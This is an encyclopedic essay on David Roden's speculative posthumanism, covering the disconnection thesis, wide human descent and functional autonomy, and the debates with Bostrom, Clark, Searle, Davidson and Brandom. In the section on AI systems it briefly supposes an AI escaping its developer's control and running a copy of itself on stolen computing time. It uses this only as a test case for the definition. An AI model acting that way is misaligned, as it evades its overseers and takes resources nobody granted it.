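# Speculative posthumanism and the limits of human-centred prediction about nonhuman minds

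## What speculative posthumanism claims

Speculative posthumanism, a position mainly in metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, holds that human technological activity could give rise to powerful agents that are not human. The philosopher David Roden, who developed the position in a series of papers and in the book *Posthuman Life* (2014), calls these agents posthumans and warns against assuming that they would share human values, ways of reasoning or experience. Artificial intelligence is one possible source of posthumans, alongside altered human bodies, synthetic organisms and minds copied onto computers.

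### The weaker claim inside Vinge's singularity

Roden started from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. These entities could then design still more intelligent ones, with each generation taking less time than the last. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The only comparison he could offer was the rise of humankind among the other animals.

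Vinge was concerned mainly with "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order from ours, rather than "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at bandwidths far above speech and might copy and merge pieces of themselves. He considered the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil" because that frame presupposes separate, unchanging minds with narrow channels between them. But these are already predictions about what such minds would be like, which are hard to reconcile with the advice to discard every model.

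The comparison with animals also leaves some room for prediction. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online exchange, one contributor pointed out that creatures with no grasp of human thought still survive among people because they track the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour while understanding very little of posthuman thought.

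An intelligence explosion of Vinge's kind requires that greater than human intelligence be possible, and that the method of producing it be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that improving the method produces greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Roden (2013) argued in *The Disconnection Thesis* that Vinge's forecast presupposes the weaker and more general claim that human technical activity might generate forms of life significantly alien to our own. This claim could be true even if Vinge is wrong, since such life might arise slowly or without any gain in intelligence.

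Roden adds one positive reason to believe it. Natural selection has produced novel forms of life before, including humans, and nothing seems special about the present that would stop it from producing more. This modest induction makes a flat denial of posthumans look arbitrary, but it doesn't show how strange they would be or how long they would take to appear.

The 2013 paper claims that descendants of living humans "could cease to be human by virtue of a history of technical alteration". Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, repeats the wording of his book: "there could be powerful nonhuman agents that arise through some human-instigated technological process". Both are claims about possibility, not forecasts. "Descendants" includes robots and synthetic organisms as well as children. Roden gives an exact test for "nonhuman", independence from human society, which requires no list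 of essential human traits.

An agent, in the ordinary philosophical sense, is something that acts, rather than something that other things only use or move. Philosophers have tended to reserve agency for humans and to tie it to emotion, reflection or valuing things, as the *Posthuman Life* reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observed. Roden requires only that an agent have some capacity to maintain itself and exploit its surroundings, whatever its psychology. He still needs posthumans to be agents, because otherwise a discarded mobile phone, having lost its human use, would count as posthuman.

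### Why "alteration" and not "enhancement"

Most writers on these subjects talk about enhancement. Enhancing a capacity means making it work better, though the philosopher Allen Buchanan has pointed out that this need not make its owner's life better. Roden finds even this limited notion of improvement too restrictive. Posthumans might lose some human capacities and gain others that humans have no concept of, and it is hard to see on what scale that would be an improvement.

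Roden's example concerns propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can state, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru or the desire to vote for a certain candidate. People constantly explain one another in these terms. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) imagines people who come to think together in a shared virtual reality made of images. A written language works because readers can sort its marks into distinct types, such as letters. In the imagined medium, which Roden adapts from the computer scientist Brian MacLennan, the slightest variation in an image could change its meaning, so users could not sort the images into types. MacLennan argued that such a system could still have a counterpart of grammar; for instance, one image could represent a program for transforming any other. Its users might eventually stop needing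 natural language. If having beliefs depends on having a language, as some philosophers maintain, they would then stop having beliefs in the familiar sense.

Such people would have given up a central human capacity and acquired one that nobody has now. Roden grants that the scenario depends on disputed positions in cognitive science, anthropology and the theory of computation, and that these may be wrong. This would be a serious weakness in a forecast, but it matters less here because Roden only needs a coherent story in which technical change leads away from the human without being an improvement.

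Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist philosopher, defines the posthuman quite differently. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, counts as posthuman any being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technological means. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
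- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to situations and other people.

His example is a recognisably human but much better life, in which someone who has just turned 170 in excellent health invents new art forms, plays elaborate games with friends and volunteers for an organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals.

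Roden offers the Borg, from the television series *Star Trek*, as a counterexample to Bostrom's account. The Borg are a collective of networked drones that gains great cognitive power and technical skill by suppressing each drone's personal capacity for reflection and agency. They look like a conceivable kind of posthuman life, yet they arise by suppressing capacities whose growth Bostrom treats as the mark of the posthuman.

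Bostrom's definition requires only one posthuman capacity, so the collective could qualify on cognition alone, provided that a collective counts as a being. The example therefore doesn't strictly refute the definition. But the collective would qualify because it is clever, and the loss of individual persons, which makes it so unlike us, would play no part. An otherwise ordinary man who was fit at 170 would also qualify. Bostrom, however, wanted a definition he could use to argue that some posthuman ways of living would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He also suspected that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity.

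One objection to Roden's neutral wording is that, if any alteration is enough, a population that technology had made duller and weaker than ordinary humans might count as posthuman. He answers that such beings would probably be unable to live outside human society, though he does not rule it out. He also does not claim that posthumans would be better or worse than humans, or even comparable with them, and he develops this neutrality into an ethical dilemma about whether anyone could judge posthumans before they exist.

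### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Readers often confuse speculative posthumanism with transhumanism, which Roden calls "an egregious mistake". Transhumanism is an ethical programme. According to *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), its supporters want enhancement technologies to be widely available, individuals to have broad discretion over their own bodies, and parents normally to have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. *Transhumanist Nietzsche* (Horvath and Lovász, 2025) describes the transhumanists' posthuman as an improved technological being that has overcome suffering. Roden regards transhumanist values as largely humanist, with technology joining education and politics as a means of cultivating reason and creativity.

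Speculative posthumanism and transhumanism are independent views. Someone who thinks posthumans are possible but dreads them is a speculative posthumanist and not a transhumanist, while a transhumanist who favours memory drugs may doubt that anything nonhuman will ever come of them, and so not be a speculative posthumanist. The two camps also don't disagree about how easy posthumans are to imagine. Bostrom, a transhumanist, concedes in *Transhumanist Values* that humans may be as badly placed to understand posthuman life as chimpanzees are to understand ours.

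Critical posthumanism comes from the humanities and criticises the picture of the human subject as unified, self-governing and set apart from animals and things. Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, says the word can refer to what comes after the human or to a position after humanism, and he adopts the second meaning. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), likewise used "posthuman" to mean the end of the conception of the human as an autonomous individual, which she thought had fitted at best those with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. Braidotti (2020), in *Posthuman Critical Theory*, links the turn to the posthuman with economic globalisation and the war on terror as well as fast-moving technology. On Herbrechter's reading of her, people whom the humanist idea of "man" never fully included may already be posthuman, in a political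 sense that requires no technology. Herbrechter himself treats posthumans as fictional figures onto which humans project their desires and anxieties.

Speculative and critical posthumanists both oppose human-centred thinking. According to Roden (2015), in *Post-singularity entities in film and tv*, critical posthumanists attack it across modern philosophy and intellectual life, while speculative posthumanists attack it in how people think about the long-run effects of technology. The speculative view has no obvious place in Herbrechter's scheme. He classes talk of beings that supplant humanity as transhumanism, whose adherents, he writes, "tend to think they know where we need to go". Roden does not say where humanity should go, and he denies knowing what posthumans would be like.

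There is a disagreement here as well as a difference of interests. Hayles argues that technology has formed human beings all along, and does not just express a ready-made human nature. She calls this process technogenesis. The philosopher Andy Clark calls humans "natural born cyborgs". For Clark, someone who works out a long calculation on paper is thinking partly with the paper, because a process that we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking outside it. Technology has changed human bodies too. Dairy farming, which Roden dates to around 10,000 BC, created an environment that favoured genes for tolerating lactose in adulthood, so early herders unwittingly altered their descendants' bodies. If technology has always shaped humans in these ways, then wired brains and semi-intelligent gadgets continue an old process. Clark concluded that to appreciate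 this is "to cease to believe in any posthuman future".

Roden accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. Minds that spread into tools and symbols can still have much in common. Doing sums on paper doesn't make anyone less rational, and reliance on public language may give all human beings a shared form of thought. But if technical history produced that shared form, a sufficiently radical change in technology could also undo it, as in the case of the people who think in images. Critical posthumanists deny that there is a fixed human nature, so they can rule out only descriptions of posthumans worked out in advance from one, which Roden is happy to give up.

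Roden's reply succeeds against Clark's conclusion as Clark states it. Humans have absorbed their tools so far, which is some evidence that they will continue to, but it does not follow that they could absorb anything. Still, Roden shows only that posthumans remain possible, and a reader persuaded by Clark can still think them improbable.

### The human case as a measure

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human traits to things that lack them, as when someone expects a machine to resent its owner. Anthropocentrism is taking the human case as the measure of everything else. Roden defines it in terms of rank, calling a humanist philosophy anthropocentric if it gives humans a superlative status that all or most nonhumans lack. The blog Synthetic Zero reproduced this definition in *An excellent and compact outline of some differences between posthumanism and transhumanism* (2014). Someone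 can avoid anthropomorphism and still be anthropocentric. For example, a sceptic who denies that a machine could have any mental life, solely because it lacks a human one, ascribes nothing human to the machine but still uses the human mind as the standard.

People who accept that posthumans are possible disagree mainly about whether humans know in advance what a posthuman agent must be like. Bounded posthumanism is the view that any posthuman agent must meet conditions on thought and agency that humans can know in advance, such as being able to give reasons for its actions. Unbounded posthumanism is the view that humans know no such conditions in advance, so only experience could settle what posthumans are like.

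Choosing between these views depends on what could limit the possible kinds of mind. It is an open question whether every agent must share something like human language and reason, whether people can learn from their own experience what any experience must be like, and whether an imagined agent that could rewrite every part of itself would break the rules that seem to bind all minds. Evolution, physics, the logic of pursuing goals, and the behaviour of animals and existing AI systems may each constrain the possibilities in ways that philosophical argument alone cannot. The most extreme version of the question may not make sense, since it concerns agents that no human could recognise as agents.

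## Posthumans defined by independence from human society

Under Roden's test for the nonhuman, the disconnection thesis, a posthuman is an agent that came out of the human world through technical change and can now live without it. The test depends only on the agent's relation to the society it came from, not on its intelligence, bodily form or values.

### Narrow and wide humans

Roden uses "human" in two senses. A narrow human is a member of the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The wide human is the planet-wide system of people, tools, languages and institutions that keep one another going, and anything that belongs to this system is also a wide human. To belong, a thing must depend on the system to keep functioning and must contribute to the system's operations to some degree. Living people are human in both senses. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and domestic animals are wide humans only,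 because Roden uses the term for everything that has a place in the human world.

Roden groups people and their equipment together because each depends on the other. Cities, financial markets and aircraft-carrier groups need people to run them, much as an animal needs its organs. People also need their equipment. To multiply large numbers, for example, they have to learn a numeral system and a routine from others. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed that this dependence goes back to the origin of the species. Once early humans used symbols, those who learned them easily had an advantage, so brains adapted to language while languages adapted to what brains could learn. If Deacon is right, the biological species is partly a product of the wider system. Roden concludes that posthumans, if they ever appear, will come from that whole system, not from human biology alone.

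### Descent without biology

Since posthumans might be machines or uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers), Roden needs a notion of descent that is wider than the biological one. He defines wide descent recursively, which means that the definition applies to its own results. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process whose cause is either:

- (A) a part of the wide human, whether biological, technological or a mixture of the two; or
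- (B) a wide human descendant.

Suppose a company builds a robot, which builds a second robot, which builds a third, with no human involvement after the first. The first robot descends from the wide human by clause A and the others by clause B. In symbols, let D₀ be the set of things that parts of the wide human produce by technical means, and let Dₙ₊₁ be the set of things that members of Dₙ produce in the same way. The wide human descendants are all the members of D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. A chain of descent can be any length, and later members need not resemble the first.

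*Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden's earlier abstract for the same volume as the 2013 paper, allowed any "replicative or productive process", which plainly covers ordinary childbirth. The published wording requires technical mediation, so it may not cover a child born without technical help. This matters little, because such a child would not leave human society as a result of technology.

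Wide descent is a very weak condition, and a toothbrush meets it. The disconnection thesis adds what is missing. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it:

- (I) has ceased to belong to the wide human as a result of technical alteration; or
- (II) is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden needs clause II because a robot built in the wild by runaway robots never belonged to human society and so cannot have ceased to belong to it. But a synthetic organism that its designers equip to live on its own from its first moment would satisfy neither clause, because it never belonged to the wide human and its designers have not left. Roden's 2018 definition closes this gap by counting something as posthuman if and only if it, or its wide human ancestors, originated in the wide human but it now acts outside.

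The two versions also differ on whether a posthuman that comes to depend on human society is still posthuman. If the grandchild of a runaway robot took a job in a human factory and came to rely on it, the grandchild would still be posthuman under clause II but not under the 2018 formula, since it would no longer act outside human society. The 2018 formula fits better with the idea that independence is what matters.

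### Why the definition does without a human essence

Most people think of being human as having a certain nature rather than as being part of something larger. Philosophers call a property essential to a kind if nothing could belong to the kind without it. If reason is essential to humans, nothing without reason could be human. A human essence would be a set of such necessary properties, and anyone who lost one of them through technology would become posthuman. Roden grants that this account is attractively simple. It would also let people map the routes to posthumanity in advance by considering the loss of each property in turn.

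Roden's argument against essences is naturalistic, appealing to what the sciences need to explain things. Essences seem unnecessary to the best explanations of how biological, technical and social structures arose. Natural selection produces new species by amplifying differences between particular organisms. Roden sees a similar process in the brain's cortex, where competition among cells can produce an orderly map of incoming signals. In both cases, the order comes from interactions between particular things rather than from a general form imposed on them.

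An argument of this kind can show that scientific explanations don't need essences, but not that essences don't exist. Biologists may explain the origin of *Homo sapiens* without mentioning any property that every human must have, but there might still be one. Roden does not need to rule out a human essence because his definition makes no reference to one. Someone who believes in a human essence can therefore accept the definition too, a point also made in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. By 2018 Roden was giving the blunter reason that nobody knows what the human essence is, if there is one.

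For a positive picture, Roden turns to the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's "flat ontology", an account of what exists that includes only "unique, singular individuals, differing in spatio-temporal scale but not in ontological status". No higher level of essences organises these individuals, and natural things have no priority over artificial ones. On this view, a species is itself a very large and scattered individual, which comes into existence at a certain time and has organisms as its parts rather than its examples. He regards the wide human in the same way.

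He also borrows DeLanda's notion of an assemblage, a whole that has powers its parts lack but whose parts, even those the whole needs, can detach and exist elsewhere. If human society is an assemblage, then belonging to it is a relation that a thing can lose without ceasing to exist. Disconnection would be an event in which some part loses that relation.

### Why isolation from human breeding is not enough

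The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species of sexually reproducing organisms as a population that is reproductively isolated from others. This isolation stops genes from passing between populations and so helps to keep them different. Under this definition, one population can split from another without any organism gaining or losing an essence.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar applied Mayr's concept to the future, proposing that posthumans would appear if and only if radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between enhanced people and everyone else. Roden likes that this proposal treats the difference as a split between populations, but he thinks reproduction is the wrong barrier to use.

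Mayr's concept does not apply to things that do not reproduce sexually, which include most of the candidates for posthumanity, such as uploaded minds. Genetic engineers can also move genetic material between living species, and if this became routine, barriers to breeding would do much less to keep populations separate. Agar also relies on a distinction between natural and laboratory reproduction that might matter little if technology produced most new forms of life.

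Roden keeps the idea of a barrier that separates populations, but the barrier he has in mind is social. The capacity for propositional attitudes, for instance, might work as a filter. People who had come to think together in images and had lost that capacity could not take part in human conversation, and so might split off from human society as a new species splits off from an old one. The capacity would mark the boundary without being part of anyone's essence.

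### Agency without human psychology

Restricting the definition to agents excludes ruined castles, the hulks of ships and discarded phones. But if agency required reflection or a sense of self, the restriction would bring part of human psychology back into the definition.

Functional autonomy is his way round this. 根村 (2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, sets out the account from *Posthuman Life* in five steps:

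1. An autonomous system has functions, which are interdependent processes that it needs at a given time in order to exist.
2. Anything that a function requires, whether an object, a state or another process, is a value for that function.
3. When the system produces a function, it enlists the values that go with it.
4. The system acquires further functions by producing ones that are values for other autonomous systems.
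5. Any system that enlists values and acquires functions in this way is functionally autonomous.

For example, photosynthesis is one of a plant's functions, and sunlight is a value for that function. The plant would die without the nuclear reactions in the sun, but they are not among its functions because they do not depend on the plant. If the plant's nectar feeds bees, the plant has also acquired a function for another system. Sunlight is a value in an objective sense, because it is good for the plant whether or not the plant or anyone else has any attitude towards it.

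Functional autonomy varies by degree. Arthritis reduces a person's autonomy by restricting movement, and a new skill increases it. A process that merely sustains itself is not autonomous. A forest fire dries out its own fuel and draws in air, but it lacks what 根村 describes as the basis of autonomy, an organisation that adjusts its own workings to changing conditions. This requirement excludes fires but still includes many things that have no thoughts.

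### Toothbrushes, pigs and AI systems

The definition gives clear answers in several cases. The toothbrush belongs to the wide human because it has a use there and people keep making it. When its owner throws it away, it loses its place in human society, but neither it nor the castle becomes posthuman, because neither is an agent.

A pet pig is an agent, and while it lives on a farm or in a kitchen it is a wide human. If it escapes and survives in the woods, it becomes largely independent of human society. It is still not posthuman, because no technical alteration gave it this independence. Even if breeding is a technology that made the pig what it is, it did not make the pig independent. Breeding fitted the pig for life with people, and the pig survives in the woods in spite of it.

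An uploaded mind that runs on rented servers and earns its rent by doing accounts is a wide human, because it depends on the human economy and contributes to it. It belongs to no biological species, so it is not a narrow human, but being a wide human is enough to keep it from being posthuman. It would still be a wide human if it thought a thousand times faster than its clients and never aged, although Bostrom's definition would then class it as posthuman.

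In 2013 Roden wrote that AI systems could not yet disconnect because people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts had to power them. This is still true in late 2026. AI systems can now work for long stretches without supervision and help write the software of their successors, but they still depend on chips, power supplies and data centres that human industry supplies and maintains. To disconnect, machines would have to obtain materials, generate power, and make and repair hardware without human help, which no present AI system can do.

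An AI system could escape its developer's control without disconnecting from human society. A copy running on stolen computing time, for example, would still depend on the electricity grid and on hardware that people maintain. This case is a problem for Roden's wording, which makes both dependence and contribution necessary for membership of the wide human. The copy would contribute nothing, so on a literal reading of clause I it would no longer belong, and if it counts as an agent, it would be posthuman. Roden elsewhere describes leaving as gaining the capacity for "independent functioning and replication outside the human network", and that description has to take priority if systems that depend on human society without contributing to it are not to count as posthuman.

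It is also doubtful whether present AI systems are agents in Roden's sense. They pursue goals, but their operators do most of their maintenance. However, a functionally autonomous system acquires functions by being useful to others, and people maintain AI systems because they are useful, just as they grow wheat and raise pigs. A system might therefore gain functional autonomy while becoming more embedded in human society, so agency and disconnection need not increase together.

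### Independence from what, and how much of it

The definition uses "if and only if", which suggests a yes or a no, but independence comes in degrees. A society of machines might generate its own power but still buy its chips from people. Another might make everything itself, but from scrap found in abandoned cities. Roden accepts that disconnection, like the formation of species, may be gradual and take much longer than a human lifetime. It may also remain partial, as when some of the people who think in images can still converse a little. Unclear cases do not make a concept useless; biologists, for example, still use the concept of species, which has many. Roden's doubts later grew, and by 2018 he thought the thesis supplies no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened.

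The definition also covers simple organisms that hardly anyone would call posthuman. If engineers modified a bacterium to survive in seawater, and it escaped and flourished, it would meet the definition because it would descend from the wide human, technical alteration would have allowed it to leave, and it would maintain itself. Speculative posthumanism concerns "powerful" agents, and on 根村's reading of the book, disconnection is a relation between assemblages with a very high level of functional autonomy. That rules out the bacterium, but only by adding a condition that is not in the definition's two clauses and for which Roden gives no threshold.

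The boundary of human society is even harder to draw. Suppose biologically ordinary settlers on Mars develop their technology until they need nothing from Earth, then lose contact with it. They have become independent of the planet-wide system by technical means, yet calling them posthuman would be absurd. One way to avoid this result is to say that they took a piece of the wide human with them. But if their colony belongs to the wide human because its people and institutions resemble those on Earth, the definition depends on what people are like, which Roden wanted to avoid.

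He could give a better answer, because he also writes that a disconnection could follow wherever the forms of association open to prospective posthumans are "disjoint" from those open to humans. On this view the settlers have not disconnected, since they could rejoin the rest of humanity at any time, just as two populations on either side of a mountain range remain one species if they could still interbreed. But this answer replaces independence with incompatibility, which is a different condition. A self-sufficient nation of robots that traded and chatted happily with people would be independent of human society but compatible with it. Most readers would want to call those robots posthuman and the settlers human, and neither condition alone gives both results.

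### Whether leaving makes anything strange

The Notre Dame reviewer points out that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, and wishes Roden had said more about the difference. When Roden discusses moral autonomy, he follows Kantian philosophers, who define it as reflecting on one's desires and principles and deciding which to act on. Posthumans might be better at this than humans. The reviewer objects that morality also involves motivation and emotion, which this account leaves out.

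The objection does not undermine the definition, because functional autonomy was never meant to amount to moral agency. Roden allows for posthumans that have at least as much functional autonomy as humans but could not answer to shared norms, and so would not be persons. But the reviewer is right that the word "agent" can mislead. Knowing that something is a functionally autonomous posthuman would not be enough to determine whether people could blame it or make an agreement with it.

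Rick Searle questioned the point of the definition in *The King of Weird Futures*, his 2015 review of the book in Utopia or Dystopia. He argued that humans have been bound up with technology since the baby sling, so nothing technology produces need count as "post" human. This argument follows Clark's, and Roden's reply to Clark answers it too. Searle's other argument is harder to answer. He could not see why something that leaves the wide human should turn out stranger than something that stays inside it. Animals isolated on an island can diverge quickly from their mainland relatives, but technology now develops everywhere at once and at great speed, and the wide human has far more resources than any breakaway enclave. Searle expected the most radical change to look less like a separation than like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared rapidly.

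In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Roden discusses, software agents trade too fast for anyone with an ordinary stream of consciousness to keep up, and their economy replaces the human one. This example suits Searle's case. If such an economy grew up inside human society, it could become very alien before it was independent of humans.

Roden replied in the comments that he had "some sympathy" with the criticism of the disconnection thesis, and called the point about where weirdness originates "extremely well made". He did not say how he would revise the thesis. The abstract that preceded the 2013 paper used the name "disconnection thesis" for a different claim, that posthuman lives might be beyond human understanding or beyond comparison with human values. The published paper used the name for the claim about independence and left open whether posthumans would be strange in those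 ways. Searle's argument supports separating independence from strangeness, but it also makes disconnection a poor guide to where the strangest minds will appear.

The definition therefore gives almost no information about posthumans. Roden writes that leaving the wide human implies nothing about something's intrinsic properties or how it left. He counts this as an advantage, since robots, altered humans and synthetic organisms could all satisfy the definition while having little else in common. It also means that any limits on how posthumans could think or feel must come from somewhere else, such as the nature of thought or agency.

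## Whether every agent must share human language and reason

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that thought and agency have a nature that a thinker can discover by reflecting on what thinking requires. If they are right, people already know that any posthuman able to think must use concepts, answer to shared standards and probably speak. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden presents this idea as an argument for bounded posthumanism, then argues against one of its most powerful modern defences, that of the American philosopher Robert Brandom.

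### From human agency to all agency

The argument has four premises, and draws conclusions from them at steps 4 and 6:

1. There are constraints on cognition and agency that every agent satisfies.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
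5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the constraints.

Kantians call such constraints transcendental, meaning that nothing could think or act without meeting them. Roden could accept that all agents share some constraints. Every agent may have to use energy, for example, but people learned about energy from physics, not by reflecting on their own agency. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which lets an agent reason from its own case to every other. This works only if reflection can separate what any agent must have from what the reflecting agent happens to have. The constraints also have to limit what posthumans could be like. "Every agent does something" is true and knowable by reflection, but it sets no such limit.

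Roden's plainest example of someone who accepts a substantial constraint is the philosopher Daryl Wennemann. His book *Posthuman Personhood* adopts the Kantian idea that agency is the capacity to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms. On this view, a person can reflect on himself and his world as a member of a community. Posthumans might then be robots or computers with unfamiliar bodies and habits, but they would have to be social and arguably able to use language.

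In *Will the Posthuman Age be Postmoral?*, a short article about the book, Wennemann (2013) separates the biological meaning of "human", a member of the species, from the moral meaning, a person. He argues that all biological humans are persons because they belong to a kind that is capable of agency. He sees no contradiction in the idea of a person who is not biologically human, but he doesn't know whether the laws of nature allow one, since nobody knows exactly how the brain produces the consciousness on which human agency depends. Whatever body a person might have, he defines a person as a being that can give laws to itself.

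Wennemann also takes seriously the worry that genetic alteration could undermine personhood. If it did, and the altered beings then flourished outside human society, they would not be agents in Wennemann's sense. They could still be posthumans in Roden's sense, because functional autonomy does not require reasons or norms.

The argument therefore works only if "agent" keeps one meaning throughout. If an agent is something that can justify what it does, the constraint holds by definition, but nobody has shown that all posthumans would be agents. If an agent is anything with functional autonomy, posthumans are agents by definition, but so are plants, which cannot justify what they do. A defender of bounded posthumanism needs a reason to think that anything that can hold beliefs or form plans must also be able to use language and give reasons.

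### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson offered such a reason in his essay *Thought and talk* (1975), later translated into Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (Davidson, 2013). Speech depends on thought, since to speak is to express thoughts. Davidson argued that thought also depends on speech, and that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret another's speech.

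Davidson begins with how hard it is to say what a speechless creature thinks. A dog seems to know that its master is home, but if the master is also the president of the bank, nobody has much idea how to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. Human choices are also ambiguous when nobody speaks. A man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer apples, red things or whatever is on his left. Davidson admits that such cases do not amount to an argument. They show at most that behaviour without speech gives too little evidence for the fine distinctions people draw between thoughts.

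In his main argument, Davidson concludes that only creatures that interpret one another's speech can have beliefs. To believe something is to hold it true, and he thinks nobody can do this without understanding that they might be mistaken. This understanding requires a contrast between true and false belief, and so a concept of belief. He claims that the contrast arises only in interpreting speech, where an interpreter has to match the sentences a speaker holds true with the circumstances in which they are true, and must sometimes attribute a mismatch to error. Other attitudes depend on belief in turn. Even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, one must have beliefs about guns, such as that a gun is a weapon.

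The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes every step of Davidson's argument true. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that another person can hold a false belief. Children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", yet on the classic tests they do not grasp false belief until about four. If those tests are accurate, belief comes before the concept of belief. Other psychologists, using tests without words, have reported that infants grasp false belief before they can talk, which would mean the concept comes before language. Davidson's argument fails in either case, though Roskies allows that the infant results may reflect something simpler than a grasp of belief.

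In a less demanding sense, the concept is only an awareness that the world can differ from what one believes. Davidson later proposed that surprise is the mark of this awareness. But infants seem capable of surprise. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

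A long look is weak evidence that an infant has noticed its own mistake, because the scene may hold its attention for some other reason. Davidson could insist that real surprise involves more than a long look. But then he could no longer use surprise as a test that doesn't depend on language, and he would need another reason to think that only speakers can recognise error.

Davidson argued from what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, and so come to see the object as part of a shared, objective world. Roskies replies that joint action might do this as well as speech, and that a creature must already see its partner as part of the outside world before the process can begin. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (2007) that Davidson shows at best that a thinker must be capable of such interaction,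 not that it must have taken part in any. If Montminy is right, a machine that had never met another mind could have thoughts, as long as it was able to communicate.

The philosopher Diana Couto suggests that Davidson never denied that speechless creatures think, and argued only that nobody could confirm that they do. This reading makes his view easier to defend but much less useful to bounded posthumanism, because the view would then limit what people could know about speechless posthumans but not what such posthumans could be.

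Even on the stronger reading, Davidson's conclusion concerns only beliefs and other propositional attitudes. Roden had already accepted that his people who think together in images might have no such attitudes. To rule them out as possible posthumans, a philosopher would have to show that nothing could act intelligently without beliefs, and Davidson's argument about error does not show this.

### From Dennett's predictions to Brandom's score

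Daniel Dennett made belief depend on interpretation but did not require believers to speak. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its nature and surroundings, and predict that it will act on them. For example, we might expect a frog to snap at a fly because it wants food. If the stance predicts a thing's behaviour well and in great detail, the thing is an "intentional system", and in Roden's account of Dennett there is nothing more to having beliefs than that. According to *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, however, Dennett held that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although people cannot in practice do without talking about them.

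Brandom agrees with Dennett that people attribute beliefs to make sense of behaviour in terms of reasons, but he thinks Dennett leaves the interpreter unexplained, since attributing a belief is itself having a thought about something. The frog's beliefs seem to depend on the people who interpret it, much as ink marks depend on readers for their meaning. If every interpreter's beliefs depended in the same way on a further interpreter, no one would have any original thoughts for the others to depend on.

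Brandom distinguishes sentience, the capacity to respond to one's surroundings, from sapience, the capacity to have and assess reasons. Brandom (1993) writes that "Sapients act as though reasons matter to them". A parrot might learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A person who says "that's red" also commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured, and others can hold her to it. For Brandom, a claim's content depends on its role in this practice, that is, on what entitles someone to make it, what follows from it, and what it commits the speaker to doing.

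In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Roden gives the example of a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper. An onlooker may be entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing the building, but not that Peter Parker is, if she doesn't know they are the same person. A friend who does know can tell that her claim commits her to Peter Parker's climbing it, even though she can't yet infer this herself. Speakers have to keep score for one another because the consequences of a sentence, and therefore its meaning, vary with what each of them already accepts.

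Brandom argues that creatures can keep this sort of score only if they have a language whose sentences contain parts such as names and predicates. If he is right, only language users who assess one another are capable of original thought, and a posthuman that thought for itself would have to be one of them.

### Plus, quus and the ticket-taker

Scorekeeping requires norms, since some inferences have to be correct and others incorrect. Brandom holds that norms come into being when creatures treat one another's actions as right or wrong, and that they don't exist independently of anyone's attitudes. He accepts that speaking animals came from animals without language and "did not arise by magic". He therefore has to explain how creatures without concepts could begin to follow norms, which Roden calls the norm-grounding problem.

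A simple answer would be that a norm is a regularity in behaviour. Against this, Brandom uses an example that Saul Kripke drew from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a girl has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an invented function called quus:

- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

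For 20 and 30, plus and quus both give 50. For 60 and 7, plus gives 67 and quus gives 5. Nothing in the girl's past answers determines which function she has been following. Changing quus's threshold from 57 to 58 gives another function that fits, and there are endless such alternatives. Whatever she answers next will fit some regularity in her earlier behaviour, so regularity alone cannot make any answer a mistake.

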